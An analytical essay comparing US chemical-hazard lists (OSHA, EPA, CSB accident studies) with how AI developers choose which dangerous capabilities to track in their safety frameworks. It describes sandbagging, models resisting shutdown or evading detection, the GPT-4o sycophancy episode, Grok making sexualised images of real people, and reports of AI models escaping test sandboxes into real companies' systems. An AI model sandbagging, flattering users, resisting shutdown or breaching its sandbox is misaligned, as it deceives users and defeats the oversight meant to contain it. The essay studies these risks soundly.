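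Several of Morton's decisions made it harder to stay within that margin. Its researchers in England had added the ortho-nitrochlorobenzene in four portions, letting the reaction die down after each one. The Paterson plant added it all at the start and then heated the mixture, which reduced workers' exposure to the chemical but increased the danger of an explosion. In 1996 the plant moved the process from 1,000-gallon to 2,000-gallon kettles and made each batch about 9 percent larger, leaving about 10 percent less cooling surface per gallon. The temperature temporarily rose out of control in five of the 25 batches before the change and in three of the six after it. Six batches are too few to prove that the change was responsible, but a larger kettle with less cooling surface per gallon should be expected to overheat more often.

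On the night of the explosion, the operators started with a mixture that was warmer than the instructions allowed. They left the steam heating on too long and began cooling too late. Near the end, one of them saw the temperature jump from 190 to 260°C in less than 30 seconds.

The safer and the dangerous versions of this process used the same ingredients and made the same product, so an inspector with a list of chemicals could not have told them apart. The PSM Standard did not cover the process, and the RMP rule, which took effect the following year, would not have covered it either. Morton's safety data sheets listed a reactivity rating of 0 for both ingredients and the dye. The CSB concluded that the dye should have been rated 1, still well below OSHA's cut-off.

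However, the Morton accident is hard to blame on the list. The company had voluntarily put the process under its own safety programme, modelled largely on OSHA's standard, and carried out a hazard analysis in 1995. When the team considered what would happen in a runaway reaction, it wrote "Not Applicable". In 1989, Morton's researchers in England had faxed the Paterson plant a review of the process that recommended emergency equipment to stop the reaction, as well as further tests. The team members said they had not known about this work. The CSB did not find that the lack of OSHA coverage had directly contributed to the accident.

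However, the outcome might well have been different if OSHA's standard had applied and Morton had followed it fully. The standard requires a hazard analysis to look at earlier incidents that could have ended in catastrophe, and it specifies what an emergency shutdown procedure must contain. Morton had left both requirements out of its own programme. The CSB believed that investigating the earlier overheated batches would probably have prevented the explosion, and that better shutdown procedures would probably have led the operators to evacuate in time.

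### T2 Laboratories, 2007

On 19 December 2007, five years after the CSB published its study, a reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories, a company with 12 employees in Jacksonville, Florida. The explosion killed four people, including one of the company's two owners, and injured 32. All but four of the injured worked at neighbouring businesses. The CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) puts the force of the blast at about 1,400 pounds of TNT.

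T2 made a petrol additive called MCMT. In the first step, molten sodium reacted with an organic compound in a solvent. The reaction gave off heat, which T2 removed by running city water through a jacket around the reactor. The cooling system had no backup that the operator could use immediately, so a single stuck valve or blocked pipe could disable it. A failure like this most likely occurred during the company's 175th batch.

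The CSB later repeated T2's recipe in a laboratory and found two reactions. The intended reaction took place at about 177°C. Above 199°C, the sodium also began to react with the solvent, violently enough to burst the test cells. T2's reactor had a safety disk set to open at 400 pounds per square inch. Once the second reaction had begun, a disk with that setting probably could not have saved the reactor, whatever its size. A disk set at 75 pounds per square inch would probably have released the pressure early enough to prevent the second reaction.

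The owners do not seem to have known about the second reaction. One of them, a chemist, had tested the process in a one-litre glass vessel and reported that the temperature never went above 193°C. That was about six degrees below the temperature at which the second reaction starts. The small vessel had not needed any cooling, so the test gave him little idea of how much the full-sized reactor would need.

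Neither federal rule covered T2's process, which used no chemical on OSHA's list or EPA's. OSHA tested the mixture from the first step and found that it did not count as a flammable liquid. The local fire department had held drills for emergencies involving T2's sodium, which reacts strongly with water. But the reaction that destroyed the plant was between the sodium and the solvent, which were both supposed to be in the reactor.

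Coverage by the PSM Standard might have made more difference at T2 than at Morton, because it would have required a hazard analysis. One of T2's design consultants had identified the need for a systematic hazard study, but the CSB found no evidence that the company ever did one. The CSB thought a thorough study would probably have led T2 to test the reaction properly and notice the limits of its cooling system.

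T2 might not have complied. The additive it produced was on a different federal list, of extremely hazardous substances that companies must report to local emergency planners. T2 filed its reports every year but left out the additive, probably because the consultant who prepared them did not know that T2 was making it. A list is easy to check, but the person checking it has to know which chemicals the company makes.

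### Known hazards and unknown ones

The CSB found that more than 90 percent of these accidents involved hazards already documented in public literature, which suggests that the lists' failures were mostly not due to unforeseeable dangers. In the CSB's *Two-Year Staff Investigation Points to Gaps in OSHA and Industry Standards* (2002), John Murphy, who led the investigation, added that federal workplace rules barely addressed the need to review such information.

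A list can leave out a hazard that chemists have already described, or one that nobody has yet discovered. A regulator can add a known hazard to the list or require companies to look it up, but a company can find an unknown one only by testing or analysing its own process, and may still miss it. In the record of chemical accidents, the hazards missing from the OSHA and EPA lists were overwhelmingly known ones. The record therefore gives little support to the claim that lists fail because of wholly new dangers, and anyone who makes that claim about AI needs other evidence.

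The December 2020 explosion at Optima Belle in West Virginia is a recent example of a known hazard. Optima Belle was drying a chlorine compound for another company, Clearon, when the compound decomposed and released gas that burst the dryer. The explosion caused an estimated $33.1 million in property damage, according to the CSB. The compound could decompose at a temperature below the maximum inside the dryer, which was about 130°C. Neither company had tested the compound thoroughly for this hazard or found adequate publicly available information on it, according to *CSB Releases Safety Video on the Fatal 2020 Explosion*, from the industrial emergency services association JOIFF.

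Neither federal rule covered the compound. AIHA (2023), an association of workplace health specialists, quotes the CSB's finding that either rule, had it applied, would have required Optima Belle to take measures to manage the risk. When the CSB then repeated its advice to OSHA, it added public databases such as PubChem to the sources that companies should consult.

T2 is the main exception among these cases. The CSB searched the literature on T2's process and found little apart from old patents, and nothing on the danger of a runaway reaction. But the hazard was only partly unknown, because engineers have long understood that a reaction that gives off heat can run away if the cooling fails, and three of T2's first ten batches had overheated unexpectedly. The owners could not have looked up what their mixture would do above 199°C, but they could have learned from published guidance on process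 safety that they needed to find out.

The 90 percent figure also deserves some caution. The CSB classified each accident by whether knowledge of the reaction was "available in open literature". Investigators can check this more easily after an accident, when they know which reaction to look for, than an engineer can beforehand, when it is one of many to consider. In 23 percent of the accidents, the CSB also had too little information to identify the type of reaction. It may still have known that the chemicals were a documented danger, but its confidence about the literature in those cases is a little surprising. I doubt this changes the basic finding, since known hazards would still be the majority even if the figure were much lower.

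People who need to know about a hazard may not learn of it even when it is in a handbook. The CSB surveyed nine companies about how they identified dangerous reactions, and five did not consider computer programs that predict such reactions valuable. One company the CSB visited had a database of more than 60,000 test results. Companies in the survey did not usually share such results with one another, partly because they feared lawsuits or wanted to protect trade secrets. At Morton, the hazard analysis team did not even get the information that was in the plant's own files.

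Many of these hazards were known, but OSHA could not easily have copied them from the literature into its list. The list includes only the names of substances and the quantities at which the standard applies, while much of what chemists know about reactive hazards concerns events, such as one substance meeting another or a mixture passing a certain temperature. A regulator who knew all about the reaction at Whitehall Leather could have added it to the list only by naming two chemicals that are much less dangerous apart.

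### Accidents that a wider rule might not have prevented

The CSB had information about causes for only 37 of the 167 accidents. In more than 60 percent of those, the company had failed to identify a hazard or evaluate it properly. Nearly half involved poor procedures for storing, handling or processing chemicals, and many accidents had more than one cause. Only one of the 37 was attributed to a previously unknown reactive hazard.

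This evidence is thin. The 37 accidents are probably not typical, because people tend to investigate and write up the worst accidents most carefully. The CSB's sources also did not use a consistent method to establish causes. But the accidents that the CSB investigated itself show a similar pattern, and this pattern limits what a better coverage trigger could achieve.

The explosion at Concept Sciences in Pennsylvania in February 1999 shows that a company can evaluate a hazard badly even when the chemical is on OSHA's list. The company was making its first full-scale batch of hydroxylamine, which the NFPA rates 3 and OSHA lists as highly reactive. It wanted a 50 percent solution, but the last recorded concentration in one of its tanks was 86 percent, and hydroxylamine can explode at around 85 percent. The explosion killed four employees and a man who worked next door. Concept Sciences knew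 the chemical was dangerous, but it had not evaluated the danger adequately or built enough protection into its equipment and procedures.

A company can follow the standard and still produce a poor analysis. It may take information about a chemical from a safety data sheet, provided the sheet contains what the standard requires, but these sheets can be wrong. Morton's sheet for its yellow dye gave a boiling point of 100°C. The CSB put the real figure at about 330°C, far above the temperature at which the dye starts to decompose. Anyone who relied on the sheet would have expected the dye to boil long before it became dangerous.

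A good analysis also depends on people who know what to look for. One of T2's owners had a degree in chemistry and the other in chemical engineering, but neither had worked with reactive processes before. A 2006 survey of 180 US university chemical engineering departments found that only 11 percent required students to study process safety. In its new recommendations after the explosion at T2, the CSB asked the American Institute of Chemical Engineers and the body that accredits engineering degrees to make reactive hazards a required part of the curriculum.

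## How AI developers choose which dangerous capabilities to track

OSHA and EPA left well-known reactive hazards off their lists because of how they chose what to include. AI developers similarly have to choose which capabilities to track, and OpenAI has published the criteria it uses.

OpenAI released its first Preparedness Framework as a trial version in December 2023. It tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Version 2, from April 2025, cut the list to three Tracked Categories and set out specific criteria for choosing them. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version.

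### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI believes only a limited number of AI capabilities could create new risks of severe harm. It looks for them through what it calls a holistic risk assessment, using its own research and, where it thinks appropriate, advice from academics, industry bodies and the US government. A capability qualifies as a Tracked Category if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

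A risk is plausible if OpenAI can identify a chain of causes leading from the capability to severe harm. It is severe if the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The release at Bhopal would meet this threshold, but the 167 reactive accidents in the CSB's study killed 108 people in total. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and that it deals with many lesser harms through its other safety work.

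A risk is net new if the same kind of attacker could not cause the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, without frontier AI. OpenAI suggests the tools available in 2021 as a baseline. If it instead compared each model with the tools available just before that model's release, those tools would include the previous model, and a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous capability without any one of them looking new.

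The harm must also be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel it at once or that it can't feasibly be put right. OpenAI doesn't explain this test, but a sensible argument for it is that a company can watch for slow, reversible harms after releasing a model and correct its mistakes. The weakness is that slow harms are often hard to trace to a cause, and OpenAI has to judge in advance whether they will be reversible.

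A risk is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations (tests of what a model can do) whose results closely track the potential for severe harm.

A capability has to pass all five tests, so an error in any one of them can keep a real hazard off the list. If each test wrongly excluded one real hazard in ten, and the errors were unrelated, only 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, of real hazards would be listed. Nobody knows the true error rates, and the errors would probably overlap, but a developer using this method is more likely to choose too few categories than too many.

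Publishing the criteria has an advantage over OSHA's method of picking chemicals that already appeared on other lists, because anyone can argue that OpenAI has applied its criteria wrongly. But OpenAI also looked at what its competitors had done, and it credits Meta's framework with partly inspiring the criteria. When several developers track the same capabilities, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, as it was for the lists that OSHA consulted.

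### Research Categories

If a capability fails the tests but could still contribute to severe harm, OpenAI may make it a Research Category. Version 2 has five of these:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction
- sandbagging, which means performing differently in safety tests than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation
- undermining safeguards
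- nuclear and radiological threats

Some capabilities are on this second list because OpenAI cannot yet measure them rigorously. Others do no direct harm but could weaken safeguards against other dangers.

OpenAI promises to study these capabilities, work on ways to measure them, and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders who oversee the framework, reviews the results and considers whether to recommend changes. But OpenAI does not promise to measure these capabilities at each major release, as it does for tracked categories, and it gives only a "potential response" for each one.

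The responses for long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards apply only if the model has already reached the High or Critical threshold in a tracked category. A model could therefore be unusually good at acting alone without triggering extra duties, as long as it stayed below High in all three tracked categories.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises a related concern about version 2. Cybersecurity is the only tracked category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. If OpenAI sets the cybersecurity threshold too high, its safeguards against misalignment will also come too late.

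### Three hazards that OpenAI stopped tracking

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 and did not make it a Research Category. It gave two main reasons: the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm, and many of them needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI also pointed to its usage rules, its investigations of misuse, and its support for laws that help people find out whether AI made a piece of content.

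Persuasion passes some of the five tests fairly easily. A political group could plausibly use a model to write a different message for each of several million voters. That would probably count as net new, because OpenAI considers scale and cost, and no campaign in 2021 could have done it cheaply.

The severity test is harder to apply to persuasion. Persuasion can cause deaths only through the actions of the people persuaded, so the causal chain is long and uncertain. But propaganda has contributed to mass killing, as radio broadcasts did in Rwanda in 1994, so it is difficult to rule out a plausible path to thousands of deaths.

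Persuasion fits the last criterion least well. Opinions usually change over weeks or years, and opponents can answer false claims in the meantime. Elections are one exception, since a country cannot easily rerun one after discovering that someone manipulated the voters. OpenAI's decision is defensible, but its own criteria do not settle the matter as clearly as its short explanation suggests.

Nuclear and radiological threats are clearly severe, but OpenAI moved them to the Research Categories for two reasons. Building a nuclear weapon takes fissile material and specialised equipment, which a model cannot supply. Governments also keep much of the necessary expertise secret, so OpenAI cannot fully study the subject outside a classified setting.

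These reasons have different implications. If the physical barriers are so high that a model's help would make no difference, the added risk is small and OpenAI was right to stop tracking it. But if secrecy prevents OpenAI from testing its models properly, it does not know how large the risk is. Secrecy is less of an obstacle for a government laboratory, which could run the tests and tell the company only whether a model had passed. OpenAI says it will consult US national security officials on how to assess these risks. Meanwhile, it builds in safeguards so that its models refuse high-risk requests about weapons, and it tests how well those refusals work.

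Autonomous replication was part of the old "model autonomy" category. OpenAI defines it as the ability to survive, make copies, resist shutdown, gain resources and commit crimes that together amount to severe harm. This ability would pass at least three of the tests, because the harm is severe by definition, no earlier software could have done it, and tracking down every copy might be very hard. OpenAI explained its decision by saying that its threat models (its accounts of how the harm would come about) were not mature enough. That is a problem for the plausible test, and probably for the measurable one too, since it is hard to design an evaluation for a danger that nobody has described in detail.

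OpenAI's definition covers only a model that does all this without using capabilities from the tracked categories, so a model that spread by hacking into other companies' servers would fall under cybersecurity. This avoids counting the same danger twice. But OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds are based on how well a model can attack computer systems, and a model might be able to copy itself to poorly protected servers long before it reached those thresholds.

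OpenAI could respond to autonomous replication by making it a Tracked Category, which it can do far more quickly than OSHA can add a chemical to its list. But it would then have to write thresholds and design safeguards for a capability that might already exist, and the purpose of a Tracked Category is to have these ready before the capability appears.

### The case for measurable hazards

A capability threshold can trigger safeguards only if developers can measure whether a model has crossed it. If OpenAI promised to strengthen its safeguards once a model became "dangerously persuasive", but had no way to tell when that had happened, it could apply the safeguards to every model or to none. Applying them to every model would be expensive, and a company under pressure to release products would probably apply them to none.

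OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in August 2026 shows how a threshold defined in advance can help a developer judge test results. OpenAI had written a definition of Critical capability in cybersecurity more than a year earlier, so staff could compare the results with it, and the company announced its conclusion within a day. Without an agreed definition, the people who wanted to continue could have argued that the results were impressive but not yet dangerous.

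The measurability criterion differs from the other four (severe, plausible, new and irreversible) because it depends on how good the available tests are, rather than on the harm and the world it happens in. A hazard can therefore fail this criterion only because nobody has found a way to test for it, which does not make the hazard any smaller.

EPA made the same kind of decision when it listed no chemicals for reactivity because it had no sound way to measure reactivity. EPA knew that reactive chemicals could be dangerous, as OpenAI knows that nuclear weapons are. Both organizations left the hazard out partly because they lacked a good test, not because anyone had shown it to be minor.

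OpenAI has handled the problem better than EPA did in one respect. EPA had no second list for hazards it could not yet measure, whereas OpenAI names the capabilities it cannot measure and commits to working on them. Outsiders can therefore ask about its progress, although OpenAI has set no deadline.

A model's abilities, like a chemical's reactivity, depend on conditions, such as the tools and software that people connect to it. OpenAI tries to account for this by testing models with the best such software available and using versions that almost never refuse a dangerous request. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do, since someone may later find a way to make the model perform better.

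Measurability is also a matter of degree, and not all of OpenAI's tracked categories would pass a strict test of it. OpenAI assesses whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon by asking it questions about the stages of that work, including how to solve problems in the laboratory. The scores are only a proxy for what a real attacker could achieve, so the Safety Advisory Group combines them with other evidence to reach what OpenAI calls a holistic judgement.

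The thresholds for AI self-improvement are even looser. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The concern is reasonable, but no standard test exists for this effect, and two managers could easily disagree about whether a model had produced it.

The more precise of the two definitions of Critical self-improvement applies if a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and can keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI could measure this quite well, but only after months of the rapid acceleration it is worried about. OpenAI therefore calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier warning sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which is much harder to define.

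OpenAI tracks self-improvement with these rough measures, so it could probably have written similarly rough thresholds for autonomous replication. The requirement that hazards be measurable leaves OpenAI a lot of room to decide how much imprecision to accept for each one.

Sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in an evaluation than in real use, could make even a good test unreliable. Chemicals don't pose this problem because they behave the same way whether or not they are being inspected. If models sandbagged often, OpenAI might no longer be able to measure a category it now considers measurable. It could respond by finding a testing method that overcomes the problem or by assuming the model has the highest level of ability it could plausibly have.

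That second option is a cautious way to deal with uncertainty. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it tightened security for Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical. OpenAI does the reverse when it chooses its categories, leaving a whole field of capability off the list when it is uncertain how to measure that field.

A developer could adopt some basic duties for any hazard that is plausible and severe but not yet measurable, so that someone is obliged to look at it before a good test exists. For example, the developer could monitor how people use a new model, or ask outside specialists to examine the model before release. These steps would cost money. Neither requires a numerical threshold, but without one it would be hard to say when the developer had done enough.

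### The return of manipulation

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks, and the new document applies parts of it to these legal duties. The new framework's list of hazards differs from that of the Preparedness Framework: it covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

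The bar for harm is also much lower. A risk qualifies if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI's definition of harmful manipulation goes beyond deaths and money to cover influence operations, election interference and other campaigns that undermine democratic processes. Under these definitions, OpenAI could no longer exclude manipulation as not severe enough.

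The table follows the three hazards, along with self-improvement, through OpenAI's frameworks.

| Hazard | Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked | Outside the framework | Listed, with no risk tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological | Tracked | Research Category | Listed, with no specific threshold |
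| Autonomous replication | Tracked as part of model autonomy | Research Category | Partly covered by loss of control, with exploratory tiers |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked as part of model autonomy | Tracked | Part of loss of control, with tiers |

OpenAI set out three tiers of risk for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical weapons. The upper two closely match its existing High and Critical thresholds. It wrote no tiers for harmful manipulation, describing its approach there as "exploratory" and saying that measures such as monitoring a model after release might work better than evaluating it beforehand.

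OpenAI's argument for monitoring has some merit. A message that misleads voters may be harmless in a test, and the damage may depend on how many people receive it and who sends it. A company can see some of this once people use its product, but not by evaluating the model alone. But monitoring detects manipulation only after it has started, and OpenAI has not named any level of persuasive ability at which it would strengthen its monitoring or withhold a model.

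The law therefore led OpenAI to add manipulation to its list, but without a threshold, which supports the argument for the measurable test. The law still made some difference, because OpenAI has now published a description of the hazard and acknowledged that its assessment is at an early stage. Critics and regulators can use these statements to hold the company to account more easily than they could when persuasion was outside the framework.

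Similarly, the new list includes nuclear threats as part of CBRN, but the upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI repeats its explanation from 2025 almost word for word, including the point about classified information, and says it will continue its research. It had not published a threshold for nuclear threats during their thirteen months as a Research Category.

OpenAI made more progress on loss of control. A model in the highest tier can work alone for long periods and avoid detection. OpenAI's example is a model that gains resources and expands its capacity despite active efforts to stop it. This is close to what OpenAI had called autonomous replication a year earlier, when it thought the threat was too poorly understood to track. OpenAI warns that most of these tiers may change substantially, but the fact that it could write them suggests that the earlier obstacle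 was at least partly a lack of effort.

### A list that the developer can change

Google DeepMind's choices show that two companies can disagree about whether a hazard is measurable. The first version of its framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research (Google DeepMind, 2024). In September 2025, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in version 3.0 because it was concerned that people could misuse highly manipulative models to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a representative said the company had developed a new set of evaluations for this, some with human participants.

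Having such evaluations does not prove that they work well enough. An experiment can show whether a conversation with a model changes a volunteer's opinion that afternoon, but inferring from this how millions of conversations would affect an election is much harder. OpenAI's own test requires results that "closely track" severe harm, and the company could reasonably argue that these do not. Google DeepMind has evidently decided that an imperfect measure is better than none. EPA could have made a similar choice about reactivity, as OSHA did when it used the firefighters' ratings.

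The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, dated 17 April. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it still lists harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, alongside CBRN and cybersecurity, and groups machine learning research and misalignment as a second type of risk. For each field, Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company does more to prevent it. Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels in some fields.

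Google DeepMind has published four versions of its safety framework in less than two years, while OSHA's chemical list has not changed since 1992. The speed is an advantage when a new hazard appears. Google DeepMind could add manipulation without a public hearing or a consultation with small businesses, and could begin testing for it at once.

Developers can stop tracking a hazard as quickly as they can start. OpenAI did not need a regulator's approval to stop tracking persuasion. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board provides oversight. The group also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. Everyone involved in these decisions either works for OpenAI or sits on its board, and the company loses money when a safeguard delays a product.

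Outsiders can check a developer's reasons if the developer gives them. OpenAI listed the changes in version 2 and explained why it had moved each category. Google DeepMind was less forthcoming about version 3.1, the only version it published without a press release. It described the change in a note added to the announcement of version 3.0, which was almost seven months old by then (Google DeepMind, 2025).

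OpenAI's list may soon change again. Constantin reported that most of the Preparedness Framework dated from December 2023 and that OpenAI no longer thought the framework suited the systems it was building. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than the current framework. It mostly described changes to safeguards, such as closer monitoring during training and better isolation of its research computers. It said little about which capabilities it would track, except that it wanted the framework to reflect future models and the environments they work in.

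In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI said it expected, but did not promise, to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical threshold. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named Astra as its first model to reach one, two weeks after announcing the revision and apparently before completing it. OpenAI did strengthen its safeguards for Astra, but the case shows that a model can reach a threshold sooner than its developer had planned for.

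### Looking for hazards that nobody has listed

All of these decisions concern hazards that someone has already thought of. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the research group SaferAI also looked at how developers search for hazards not yet identified. It scored twelve companies’ frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, at 8 percent.

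The median score for identifying risks was 16 percent. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to find previously unknown risks, because they focused on categories they had chosen in advance and described no process for detecting new ones. One such process is open-ended red teaming, in which testers explore what a model can do without a fixed list of dangers.

OpenAI's commitment to finding new risks seems to have weakened. The 2023 version of its framework included a continuing search for unknown kinds of catastrophic risk as one of its main elements. In version 2, OpenAI says it will review its Tracked Categories periodically or when it learns significant new information. It still assesses risks broadly when it chooses those categories, but responding to new information is a weaker commitment than searching for it.

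SaferAI scored what companies had written, which may differ from what they do. A developer might run open-ended tests on every model without mentioning them in its framework, or promise such tests and not run them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* also acknowledges that the scores measure whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that the scoring involved subjective judgement. SaferAI published a quotation and an explanation for each of its 780 scores, so readers can identify the scores they disagree with.

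Some of the scores are probably out of date. When METR compared the same twelve companies' policies in December 2025, Anthropic's was at version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's at 3.0. Both companies have since revised their policies, and OpenAI has added a second framework. A low score in 2025 is weak evidence about any one company now, although the pattern across all twelve is harder to dismiss.

Unknown hazards are likely to be a larger share of the problem for AI than they were for chemical plants. Most of the hazards in the CSB's study were already known, so a plant that checked carefully for them would have avoided most of the trouble. But chemists had been publishing their findings about dangerous reactions for generations, while developers of frontier models have only a few years of published tests, mostly on models much less capable than the ones they are building now. SaferAI argues that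 these developers are also less able to learn from accidents as older industries did, because AI capabilities can improve quickly and unpredictably and some of the possible harms would be irreversible.

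## Testing the tracked categories against AI incidents

The CSB tested the chemical lists by asking which of 167 accidents they covered. The same test works for AI on a small scale. For each of four cases, the questions are whether people knew about the hazard beforehand, whether a tracked category covered it and, if not, why not, and whether a longer list would have helped.

Three of the four cases are real events and one is a body of research. All four involve hazards that got past a list in some way, so they cannot show how often that happens. They also leave out successes, such as OpenAI's decision to pause work on Astra after a warning under a tracked category.

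### The agreeable chatbot

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. Within three days it was clear that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and started restoring the old version the next day.

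OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. The company's published rules for model behaviour also discouraged sycophancy, but updates did not have to pass a test for it before release. Some expert testers said the new version "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its other tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked it.

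People often like to hear that they are right, so a trial that measures what users like is a poor way to detect sycophancy. The update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Testing each change separately could not have revealed this combined effect.

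No tracked category covered sycophancy. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework only nine days before the release began, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Keeping persuasion on the list would probably not have helped, because a persuasion test measures whether a model can change people's minds, and a sycophantic model mostly confirms what they already think. OpenAI also checked for catastrophic risks only in models that might be at the frontier, and it had expected this update to be fairly subtle.

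A specific entry for sycophancy would have helped, because developers can test for it quite easily. OpenAI began adding such tests after it withdrew the update. It also promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or an unreliable personality, even if it could judge them only by rough measures or testers' impressions. This standard of evidence is looser than the one OpenAI uses to choose its tracked categories.

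Later figures suggest how many vulnerable people a change in ChatGPT's personality could affect. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of users in a given week, or 1.2 million of roughly 800 million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. A similar share showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many people are already in distress when they talk to it. OpenAI responded by adding emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models, again outside the Preparedness Framework.

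One developer, xAI, did include sycophancy in its framework. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) cites the GPT-4o episode, but treats sycophancy as a trait that could make AI harder for people to control, not as a danger to the person using the chatbot. xAI set no limit on sycophancy. It set a lenient limit on dishonesty, which a model met if it lied in less than half of the cases on one benchmark.

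### Sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or placing them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

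The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated a higher figure of about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the group examined a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the results to the 4.6 million that Grok had made in that period. The figure for children rests on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. The estimates also count images, not people, and a sexualised image does not always show a real person who objected to it, but the scale is not in serious doubt.

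This hazard was well known. An app called DeepNude was already removing women's clothes from photographs in 2019, and so many imitators followed that such apps now have a name, "nudifiers".

xAI last updated its 2025 framework on 30 December, the second day of the period that the nonprofit studied. The framework has two main categories, malicious use and loss of control. The section on malicious use promises stronger safeguards against weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, large-scale violence and major cyberattacks. For other misuse, xAI relied on a basic policy of refusing requests that showed a clear intent to commit crimes with a risk of severe harm.

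xAI also described X as a kind of early warning system. Because people used Grok in public there, the company could watch for risks "such as the kind contemplated herein" and respond rapidly. The images appeared on that same platform, in full view, but they were not the kind of risk that the framework dealt with. X restricted the feature on 14 January, more than two weeks after the requests began, and Engadget noted reports that the separate Grok app could still undress people.

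xAI's next list was longer but had the same gap. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, names four main areas of risk: CBRN threats, offensive cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation. xAI took these from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. It mentions harm to fundamental rights and leaves itself room to assess other risks, but none of the four areas is about sexual images. The company had revised its list to match a regulator's, and its own worst-known incident had left no obvious mark on it.

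A longer list would probably have helped more here than in any other case. The hazard is easy to name, and a tester can check for it by giving the model a photograph and asking it to undress the person.

EU lawmakers responded by adding the hazard to their own list. European law had dealt with deepfakes only indirectly, through rules on privacy and transparency. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the work in the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that people had perceived a "lacuna in the law". The law firm Paul, Weiss lists a ban among the main changes to a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, before the Grok images appeared. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the agreement on the ban to the global outrage over Grok.

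The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the images appeared. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, companies may not sell in the EU systems that can make such material unless the systems have adequate safeguards against it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The new entry covers realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or of the person "engaged in sexually explicit activities", according to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Many of Grok's users asked for images that put a stranger in a bikini, and these may not meet either description.

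### Security tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations. Anthropic had managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the access. It later found a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

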